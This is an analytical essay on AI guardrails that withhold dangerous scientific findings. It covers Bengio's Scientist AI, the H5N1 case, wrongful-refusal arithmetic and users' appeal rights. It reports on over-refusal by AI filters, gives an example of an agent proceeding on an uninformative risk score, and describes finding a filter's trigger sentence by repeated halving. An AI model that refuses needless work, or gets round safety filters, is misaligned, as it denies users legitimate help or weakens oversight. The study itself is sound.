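Topic filters block a lot of harmless work, and checks on users cannot show what others might do with a user's results. Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put forward in 2025, is the clearest proposal for judging directly whether an answer is dangerous. Chatbots learn to imitate people and win their approval, whereas Scientist AI would learn only to explain its data and estimate how likely statements are to be true. It would treat "someone wrote that this virus is harmless" as a fact about the writer, and estimate separately whether the virus is harmless. The designers want a predictor with no goals of its own, so that its training never rewards it for skewing an estimate.

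*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a guardrail that would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an answer breaks at least one of them, and reject the answer if that probability exceeds a limit. The guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the riskier AI, since the guardrail could presumably do the work itself. One practical answer is that companies have already built the riskier models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

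The 2026 version of the rule limits how much an answer can multiply the odds of harm. If *p* is the probability of harm when the system answers and *q* the probability when it doesn't, the system withholds the answer when log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) reaches the limit. If the limit corresponds to doubling the odds, the system would withhold an answer that raised the risk of a catastrophe from one in a billion to three in a billion, but release one that raised it from 10% to 15%. The second answer does far more expected harm, but it multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. Bengio and colleagues set a minimum probability to keep the logarithms finite. A designer could raise that minimum to ignore tiny risks, and then choose a stricter limit for larger ones.

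LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. The argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, which would account for most needless withholding and most missed hazards, so it provides no estimate of how often either would happen.

### Replaying the H5N1 decision

Nobody has reported running the H5N1 papers through such a system. Suppose, though, that its designers had defined the harm as someone using the published methods to start an outbreak. The board's reasons suggest how the estimate would have changed between December 2011, when the government adopted the advice to redact, and the vote in March 2012.

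Fouchier's clarification that ferrets survived the airborne virus would have lowered the estimate, though only slightly if the system also had data on how the wild virus behaved in ferrets. The classified briefing might have raised or lowered it, but a company's system would not have had the briefing. The field data on natural strains would have made little difference, because they mainly concerned what the virus might do by itself. The discovery that nobody could send the details privately to flu laboratories would have made no difference, since it did not affect how dangerous full publication was.

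Yet that discovery probably did the most to change the board's advice, because it made withholding more harmful. The board weighed the benefits of publishing against the risks, but a system that only compares estimated harm with a limit ignores those benefits. If its estimate for Fouchier's paper had been well above the limit in December, it would probably still have blocked the paper in March, when two-thirds of the board's voting members wanted it published.

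A different definition of harm would have brought some of the benefits back into the calculation. If the designers had chosen "a severe flu pandemic from any cause", the system would have compared the chance of a pandemic if the paper was published with the chance if it was withheld. Better surveillance and continued virus sharing would then have counted in favour of publishing. The system would also have had to estimate whether laboratories could use the mutations in time, which the NSABB minority doubted because existing surveillance was "ill-equipped" to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Benefits unrelated to pandemics, such as a better understanding of how viruses adapt to new hosts, would still not have counted.

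*AI Safety* (2026) describes a Scientist AI guardrail that estimates likely benefits as well as harms and uncertainty. That is closer to what the board did, but someone would still have to decide how much benefit justifies a given risk.

A single number would also have hidden why the board split 12 to 6. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) considers competing theories, each with its own estimate of the harm. In an invented example, publication has a 0.1% chance of leading to serious harm if the airborne virus is mild, and a 2% chance if it is as deadly as its parent. Weighting the theories two to one in favor of the mild one, to match the vote, gives an average of about 0.7%, so a system with a 1% limit would release the paper. Bengio suggests using the most alarming theory for a cautious upper bound, which here is 2%, and the system would then withhold the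 paper.

The average would be the same if all 18 members had independently settled on 0.7%. But when the figure comes from a disagreement about the virus, more experiments could move it close to 0.1% or 2%, which is a good reason to run them before deciding. The average would also leave out the members' unanimous view that there needed to be a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate use for them.

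Scientist AI could report the statements behind its estimate, so a person would not have to rely on the number alone, but other software might still do so. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent was handling an appeal to restore a video. A separate predictor gave the agent's planned step a risk score of zero. The agent concluded that "all conditions for the protocol are satisfied" and went ahead with its original plan, although the score had not confirmed any of those conditions.

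### The arithmetic of rare hazards

Dangerous questions are rare, so most of the questions that even an accurate system refuses will be harmless. Suppose people ask a million questions, of which ten are dangerous. A system that refuses 99% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the harmless ones will refuse about 10 dangerous questions and 10,000 harmless ones. These rates are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with different ones.

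| Dangerous questions per million | Share of dangerous questions caught | Share of harmless questions refused | Dangerous questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1% | 9.99 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 |

Raising the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% stops one more dangerous question for about every 11 million questions asked. Cutting wrongful refusals from 1% to 0.1% lets a system answer 9,000 more of every million harmless questions. Unless a single missed question could be catastrophic, developers would gain more from reducing wrongful refusals. Several current systems refuse well over 1% of the harmless biology questions in published tests, though those tests deliberately include difficult cases.

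In the example, only about one in 1,000 of the refused questions is dangerous. With no other information, the system should therefore give each one about a 0.1% probability of being dangerous, even though it catches 99% of the hazards. Refusing at 0.1% makes sense only if a missed hazard does at least about 1,000 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is easy to believe for a question about making a virus more contagious, but not for one about picking a lock.

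People could check the refusals. At six minutes per refusal, this would take about 1,000 hours for every million questions in the first row and about 11 hours in the fourth.

Better engineering can reduce both errors but cannot always eliminate them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that software can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, software that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof does not show how often mistakes would occur in practice, so it is not evidence that guardrails work badly.

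*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes that Scientist AI reject questions with a very improbable premise, especially where harm could result, because its estimates become unreliable for such questions. This safeguard could make wrongful refusals more common for new discoveries, since surprising findings often look improbable at first. In 2013, a system with this safeguard might have rejected a question about an eighth type of botulinum toxin, which existing antitoxins could not stop, even though doctors treating patients would have needed an answer.

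### Speed, and the same mistake everywhere

The NSABB took more than five weeks to reach its first recommendation on two papers. Software could score a paper far faster. It could also score hundreds of versions, each with a different passage removed, to find the smallest cut that brought the risk below the limit. American officials took more than 60 years to release a file on Laos, whereas software could reassess old refusals whenever the evidence changed. But the predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so it could use new evidence only after retraining or if someone included that evidence with the question.

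Speed will matter more if AI produces many more findings. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of generating a scientific idea to approach zero, leaving experiments as the main constraint. No committee could read all those ideas. But if one system can generate a dangerous idea at almost no cost, another probably can too, so withholding it may not delay anyone for long.

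Using the same software everywhere makes it less likely that any laboratory will release a dangerous finding, but more likely that all of them will withhold a harmless one. Suppose 100 laboratories each review the same harmless finding, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly withholding it. About five will withhold it, and a researcher can get it from any of the others. If all 100 use one program with the same error rate, there is a 5% chance that nobody can get it.

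If the finding is dangerous and each laboratory has an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%, and one release is enough to make it public. With a single shared program, the chance is 5%. Szilard's plan to keep fission research private collapsed this way when Joliot's laboratory refused to join. A shared program therefore contains hazards better, provided everyone uses it, but it makes needless withholding much harder to get around.

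AI companies are between these extremes. One system may provide hazardous information that another withholds, but their mistakes can overlap. In one biology test, for example, most of the models answered every question on the same hazardous topic. Tomašev and colleagues list "cognitive monoculture" among the limitations of AI scientists, and guardrails built from similar data could have the same weakness. Users would then face some of the shared program's needless refusals without its full protection.

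### What a refusal gives away

A user can learn something from a refusal, much as Flerov inferred a secret bomb project from missing papers. How much the user learns depends on the system's accuracy. In the first row of the table, only about one refusal in 1,000 involves a real hazard, so a refusal reveals little. If the system wrongly refused only 0.001% of harmless questions, about half its refusals would involve real hazards. Refusing fewer harmless questions therefore makes each refusal a better guide to where the hazards are.

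A user can also reword a question many times to find where refusals begin, which Fouchier could not do with the NSABB. A company could make that point harder to find by limiting repeated attempts or refusing some harmless questions at random, but random refusals would bring back the needless withholding that the more accurate system had removed.

In principle, the 2026 rule accounts for what a refusal reveals. A revealing refusal raises *q*, the probability of harm if the system doesn't answer, so answering looks less harmful by comparison. But the rule's only options are answering and not answering, and in these cases the answer would usually reveal more.

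### One question at a time

The NSABB read whole manuscripts and questioned their authors, but a system that judges single answers may see only a small part of a project. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases could add up to a larger danger. If 100 answers each raised the odds of a harm by 5%, and their effects compounded, together they would multiply the odds by about 130.

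The predictor's design makes this harder to prevent. To stop it from developing goals, the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes that it keep no memory of earlier questions. The 2026 paper allows the surrounding software to include a history of those questions when it asks for an estimate. But the 2025 paper warns that feeding a system's answers and new observations back into it can turn it into an agent. The designers would have to give the predictor enough history to recognise a dangerous project without recreating the risk that it develops goals.

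Bengio and colleagues also suggest a total risk budget that shrinks as the system releases answers. This would limit the overall danger, but the result could depend on timing. A vaccine researcher might get an answer in January and a refusal in November because other people's questions had used up the budget.

Context can also make a question look safer. A request for a toxin's structure is less worrying if earlier messages show that the user is designing an antidote. A system given only one question could therefore refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones more often than a system given the context of the whole project, although users can invent a reassuring history.

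### Standards set in advance

Human reviewers can discover what they care about while they argue over a case, but with Scientist AI, people must define the harm and set the limit before anyone asks the first question. Bengio and colleagues describe choosing the right definition as an important and very difficult normative question, which they do not try to answer.

If the standard is set early, outsiders can criticise it before anyone has a stake in a particular paper, and an agency cannot quietly tighten it when one of its critics submits a memoir for review. Designers must also settle questions that a committee can leave vague, such as whether the harm includes accidents in unsafe laboratories that repeat the work.

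If a rule's wording is unclear, the system considers every plausible reading. This keeps it from confidently choosing the wrong one, but it also makes the system more cautious when the wording is vague. Suppose a rule has five plausible readings, and an answer has an independent 1% chance of breaking each. The chance that it breaks at least one is about 5%, so a system with a 2% limit would refuse the answer, even though it would be acceptable under any single reading. Officials who wrote a loose rule might never notice this effect, because the refusals would fall on users.

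### Findings no person has seen

The biggest difference is that human bodies reviewed findings somebody already had. Fouchier could correct the board's impression of his virus, Bernstein could sue for permission to publish his program, and wartime inventors could return to their secret patents when the orders ended. If an AI system produces a new result and withholds it before anyone reads it, nobody can do any of these things.

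Bengio and colleagues' system gives the same "no prediction" signal whenever it withholds an answer, and it may also withhold one when it is too uncertain. A chemist who received that signal could not tell whether the system had found a new poison, misread the question or failed to reach a conclusion.

Tomašev and colleagues describe AI scientists that would propose hypotheses, plan experiments and carry out whole research projects with minimal human supervision. A guardrail inside such a system could stop a result before any person saw it. This is not yet the usual case. Most chatbot refusals concern material that people have already published, and a researcher at Anthropic saw the attack on HAWK before the company decided how to disclose it.

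Software might supply part of the missing defence. *CourtGuard* (2026) uses one model to argue that an AI's answer breaks a written policy and another to defend the answer by citing the policy's provisions. The defending model could challenge a misreading of the policy, but to correct a factual mistake, as Fouchier did, it would also need the experimental records. Unlike an author, it would have no stake in the result and no reason to raise the matter again in five years.

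Someone must also decide what happens to a withheld result. If the system deletes it, nobody can release it once an antitoxin exists or everyone has replaced a broken cipher. If the system stores it, the company accumulates dangerous findings that thieves and foreign governments would want. This was less of a problem for Breit's committee because the physicists kept their own papers and could publish them after the war.

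Arguably, people can audit software more thoroughly than they can audit a committee. LawZero describes Scientist AI's predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable." Keim would not say how he voted on Fouchier's paper, but a system could log each estimate with the limit applied, the evidence used and its stated reasons.

Auditors could also rerun a decision with one fact removed and measure how much the estimate changed. The predictor keeps no memory, so the same question should always produce the same estimate. With the H5N1 papers, this test would show how much the ferret clarification mattered. It could not have been run on the board, because its members could not forget the clarification and vote again.

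Auditors could confirm from the log that the system had applied its rule consistently, but the log would be less informative about whether an estimate was right. Bengio and colleagues concede that the predictor might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which would not appear in its explanations. Outcomes would be little help either, because auditors would need to follow about 3,000 similar releases and find no harm to be 95% confident that answers rated at 0.1% risk carry no more than that. If the system withheld those answers, there would be no releases to follow. To judge whether it should have withheld a particular finding, an auditor would have to read the finding.

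## Who can appeal when software withholds knowledge?

An auditor may conclude that software was wrong to withhold a finding, but this doesn't help the person who asked for it unless someone then releases it. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one researcher describes asking whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus replicates in them. OpenAI's filter blocked the answer. The researcher thought it had reacted to the words "virus" and "replication".

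To overturn a refusal, a researcher would need notice, a reason, a new reviewer, a deadline and someone with the power to release the answer. Software that quietly weakens its answer instead of showing an error message gives no notice. The reason has to be specific enough to dispute. A researcher told "this looks like a request for help growing a virus" could explain that it isn't, but one told only "biology" would have nothing to dispute. The reviewer should not be whoever made the first decision, or the same model run again. Without a deadline, a company can refuse by never deciding, and a reviewer who cannot release the answer can only offer an opinion. The US panel that hears appeals about classified documents can order their release, but its cases routinely take more than a decade.

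### The censor's burden

American courts worked out most of these requirements in a case about a film. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a cinema in Baltimore, challenged Maryland's rule that state censors must see every film before it was shown. He refused to submit *Revenge at Daybreak*, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution of 1916. Maryland convicted him of showing it without permission.

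In 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. It allowed states to review films in advance only with three safeguards, all of which Maryland's law lacked. The censor must prove that the film is not legally protected. Any restraint before a judge rules must only preserve the status quo, and for as short a time as possible. A court must also reach a final decision promptly. In practice, the censor has a fixed, brief period in which to "either issue a license or go to court", according to the encyclopedia entry *Freedman v. Maryland 380 U.S. 51 (1965)*.

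Before *Freedman*, a Maryland censor who did nothing kept a film off the screen until the exhibitor sued. The safeguards in that decision required the censor to sue and prove the case instead. Judge Patel found the same safeguards missing when she ruled for Daniel Bernstein in 1996.

The ruling is only partly suited to dangerous science. If a cinema shows an illegal film, the state can prosecute the owner afterwards and stop later showings. Nobody can recall a published method for making a virus more contagious, so placing the whole burden on the censor is riskier. But the limit on delay adds little risk, because the finding stays secret until someone decides.

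### Why the safeguards do not bind companies

The First Amendment restricts the government. If Anthropic or OpenAI declines to answer under its own policy, an American user cannot use the amendment to demand that a judge review the refusal by a deadline, just as an author cannot use it to make a magazine print an article. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2019, in a case about a private operator of public-access television, that running a forum for other people's speech does not by itself make a company part of the government.

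Official pressure can change who is able to appeal. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books. Although the commission had banned nothing, the Court treated its pressure as censorship. Officials are still allowed to try to persuade a company, so a similar case about AI would depend on whether the company had reason to fear punishment if it said no.

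A law that required AI companies to refuse certain questions would make the case much stronger, because the government would have made the decision that the company's software carried out. A company could challenge the law, and a user might be able to as well, since the Court recognised a right to receive information in 1965, when it struck down a rule that made people ask the post office for foreign political mail. The government could reply, much as it argued about encryption code, that the law regulates what an answer enables someone to do and not the ideas in it. Courts also haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects machine-written text. Even if the user won on both points, *Freedman* would guarantee a fair procedure but wouldn't entitle the user to the answer.

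### Three European rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users contest an online platform's decision to restrict their accounts or content, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Users can complain to the platform, which must not leave the review entirely to software. Whether or not they complain first, they can also go to an outside body, which must be "impartial and independent" and charge them little or nothing (Hughes, 2026, *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). The outside body's ruling is not binding, so it cannot make the platform release anything.

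Users have won many appeals against online platforms' decisions. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of them.

These figures show that review often changes the result, but they are a poor guide to how often first decisions are wrong, because people choose which ones to appeal. The reversal rate also varies widely between businesses. Maynard calculates in *DSA appeals* that the shopping site SHEIN reversed its decision in 93.5% of the complaints it ruled on, and YouTube in 9.6%. Internal review can also become less useful over time. Arimont (2026) cites a study in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* by the campaign group HateAid, whose success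 rate for internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. However, those complaints mostly asked platforms to remove content rather than restore it.

The DSA would probably not cover the enterovirus question. Its complaint procedure protects users' posts and their access to the service, but the researcher wanted something the company had never shown to anyone. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six services whose decisions the centre reviews, all social media platforms. Anthropic treats only some features of Claude.ai as falling under the act, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

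A ChatGPT user might have a better argument for being allowed to appeal. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and accepts that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions". It also counts some warnings to users as service suspensions. A user could argue that a refusal is a small suspension too, but most refusals leave the rest of the service working.

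On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which puts it under the strictest tier of duties in the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The tier requires companies to assess risks to fundamental rights, including the freedom to receive information, and to pay for yearly independent audits. An auditor could therefore ask whether ChatGPT refuses too much. But the act's complaint procedure is for users of online platforms, which the act defines separately from search engines, so the designation does not give users a way to appeal a refusal.

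Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions that software makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Where the regulation allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. This comes close to a working appeal, but it probably doesn't cover most refusals to answer a question, because the filter assesses the question rather than the person, and missing one answer is rarely as serious as being denied a loan.

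Article 22 fits better when a company judges the user. In June 2026 OpenAI explained that users who had recently made many risky-looking requests could face extra checks on everything they asked, including questions unrelated to biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions using "account trust signals" to reduce mistaken blocks. A scientist who lost an account and months of work this way could argue that the decision affected them significantly.

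Article 86 of the AI Act would help least. It gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, school admissions and credit scoring, but not answering scientific questions. Even where the article applies, it provides only an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, without a new reviewer or the power to change the result.

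### What the companies offer

The table shows what a user could do about a refused answer in late 2026, based on the companies' help pages and, for ChatGPT's message, a user's report.

| Service | What the user sees | Route for a refused answer | Who reads it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Usually a notice that an older model has taken over | "Send feedback" | Not stated | None stated |
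| ChatGPT | "This content can't be shown" | Thumbs-down button; support staff or chat if blocks recur | Not stated | None stated |
| Gemini | No standard wording on the help pages | "Bad response" button | "Specially trained teams" | None stated |

None of these pages gives figures for how many refused answers users dispute or how many the company later releases. OpenAI and Anthropic also file complaint figures under the DSA, but their summaries of those filings do not mention refused answers.

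Claude gives users the clearest notice. When Fable 5.2's filter stops a question, a label shows which model answered instead, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that Anthropic first planned to weaken, without telling users, some answers about training advanced AI models, but switched to a visible downgrade after researchers protested.

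The reasons given for automated refusals are vaguer. The notice that Constantinides saw, as quoted on bede.im, said that the safeguards "can sometimes flag biology-research-adjacent work", which describes the filter but doesn't explain what was wrong with the question. The filter also checks files and search results, so it may have flagged text the user never typed.

Anthropic has an appeal form, but *Safeguards warnings and appeals* offers it to people whose accounts the company has banned. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals. In the previous six months, it overturned 1,700 bans out of 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. More of the bans may have been mistakes, or reviewers may have become more lenient. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations or show how many bans involved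 science. The stated reason for a ban can also differ from the concern behind it. The scientists whom Anthropic banned for breaking its location rules could have appealed only about where they were, not about what they were studying.

In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research*, a user quotes a ChatGPT message saying that OpenAI is especially careful with biological research that could pose safety risks, and that eligible researchers can apply for trusted access. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests asking a narrower question. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks clearly harmless work, users can send support the exact message, the time, the request number and a short description of the task.

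OpenAI promises in *Transparency & content moderation* to reverse an enforcement action if an appeal succeeds. The actions it lists include closing accounts and blocking search results, but not declining to answer. For British users, OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* sets a 10-business-day target for reviewing appeals and complaints, though the company follows up only if it has something to ask or add.

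Some users doubt that anyone reads their appeals. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter reports losing an account after pasting in security specialists' résumés, which contained phrases such as "exploit development". OpenAI rejected the appeal in what the recruiter took to be a form letter and refused to consider a second appeal. A virologist in Taiwan wrote in the trusted access thread that OpenAI's help bot kept repeating advice to apply through an institution that had no suitable account. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page lists an AI chat as the contact point for European users, along with a telephone number. Both users' accounts are one-sided, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how common such cases are.

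Sometimes the company has not built a way to undo a decision. Businesses that run services on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, and OpenAI can block an identifier after serious violations. OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells developers that the company "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so even a reviewer who agreed with the user could not restore it.

Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, users can appeal only when Google restricts their account, through a link in the notice. They can report a single bad answer with the feedback button. People review these reports, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, but Google keeps reviewed reports separate from the user's account. This protects privacy but makes it hard to send the user a corrected answer.

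### Reasons that reveal the hazard

Companies could fix the missing deadlines and forms with money and staff, but giving reasons is harder. Suppose a chemist asks for help improving a painkiller, and the software stops because a molecule it designed would be a new poison. It could tell the chemist that a filter acted, that the topic was toxicology, or that the third molecule was the problem. The last reason would be the most useful to both an honest chemist and a poisoner.

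Most refusals have no such secret behind them. But if a company gave full reasons only in the harmless cases, a vague reason would signal real danger, so the company would have to give the same level of detail for every refusal on a topic. For ordinary chatbot questions, naming the topic and the rule is reasonable. That would have let the enterovirus researcher respond to the objection, and an attacker would learn little from it beyond the company's published policy.

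Hiding which passage triggered a refusal protects less than it seems to. If one sentence in a 1,000-sentence document sets off the filter, a user can find it in about 10 attempts by repeatedly cutting the text in half and trying again. A company can slow this down by limiting attempts or charging for them. Anthropic bills customers for biology refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. This also charges honest users for mistaken refusals. Constantinides found that Opus 5.5's refusal cost half as much as DeepSeek's complete answer.

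When revealing the reason for a refusal would be dangerous, someone other than the user can examine it. British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see secret evidence and argue for a person who may not see it. The advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person after reading the secret material, so in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights required the government to disclose enough of the allegations for the person to give the advocate useful instructions. In 2025, the EU's highest court applied a similar idea to automated credit decisions. A company that says an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

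A cleared biologist could do the same for a refused answer by reading the question, the withheld text and the software's reasons, and asking the user about the project. The work might be manageable. About 3.5 people appealed for every 100 accounts that Anthropic banned in early 2026. If users contested the 10,000 harmless refusals in the earlier example at the same rate, a reviewer who spent six minutes on each appeal would need about 35 hours. Difficult cases would take much longer, and each additional reviewer could leak a real hazard. Outside reviewers also depend on the company to show them everything. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, found that platforms' limited participation and information-sharing already hinder the European dispute bodies, which handle less dangerous material, such as social media posts.

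Appeals alone would miss many errors, because most people rephrase the question or use another model rather than appeal, and nobody can contest a result that software withheld before anyone saw it. Auditors could draw a random sample of all refusals and have cleared specialists judge them. Random samples work badly for finding hazardous answers that the software allowed, because these are so rare that thousands of answers might contain none. To find them, auditors would do better to concentrate on answers that the software rated just below the level at which it refuses.

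Companies could publish the results without revealing any hazard. Researchers who saw a high rate of wrongful refusals in virology would know to use another tool, while an attacker would learn almost nothing from it. The rate of missed hazards by topic is more sensitive because it shows where the filter is weak, so a company might publish only the overall rate and give auditors the rates by topic. Anthropic says on its help page that its biology filters have some of its lowest rates of mistaken refusals, but it does not give the rates.

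An expiry date on a restriction helps when neither side can prove its case yet. OpenAI's June notice described its account-wide checks as temporary, although new risky-looking activity could extend them. Refusals could expire too. A company could keep the question, with the user's permission, run it again whenever it changed its filter, and tell the user if the result was different. For a serious hazard, the expiry date should trigger a new review rather than automatic release, since the antitoxin or the replacement cipher may not be ready by then.

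### Who answers for each error

If an answer from an AI system helps someone carry out an attack, the attacker is primarily responsible, but the company would also face investigators and probably lawsuits. Victims would have to show that the answer made a difference, which could be difficult if the same information was in print or another model would have supplied it. Even so, the company would have to explain a recorded conversation with a particular user on a particular date.

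If a refusal delays a cure, the scientist who asked usually has no grounds to sue. They agreed to terms that let the company decline, and no general law requires it to answer. They could also rarely prove that the delay mattered, since the project might have failed anyway.

Patent law has one precedent for making the side that withholds pay. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an inventor can claim compensation from the government for the damage a secrecy order causes. This covers only part of the loss, because the people who would have used the invention receive nothing, but it requires officials to put a figure on some of the harm. An AI company could do something similar on a small scale by refunding mistaken refusals and making the same executive responsible for both the refunds and missed hazards.

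Responsibility is least clear when companies and officials decide together, as they have with the unpublished attacks on internet cryptography. The company may answer a user's complaint by saying it consulted the government, and the government may answer a lawsuit by saying the company chose freely. A court would need their private messages to find out who made the decision, and the government could ask the court to keep those messages secret.
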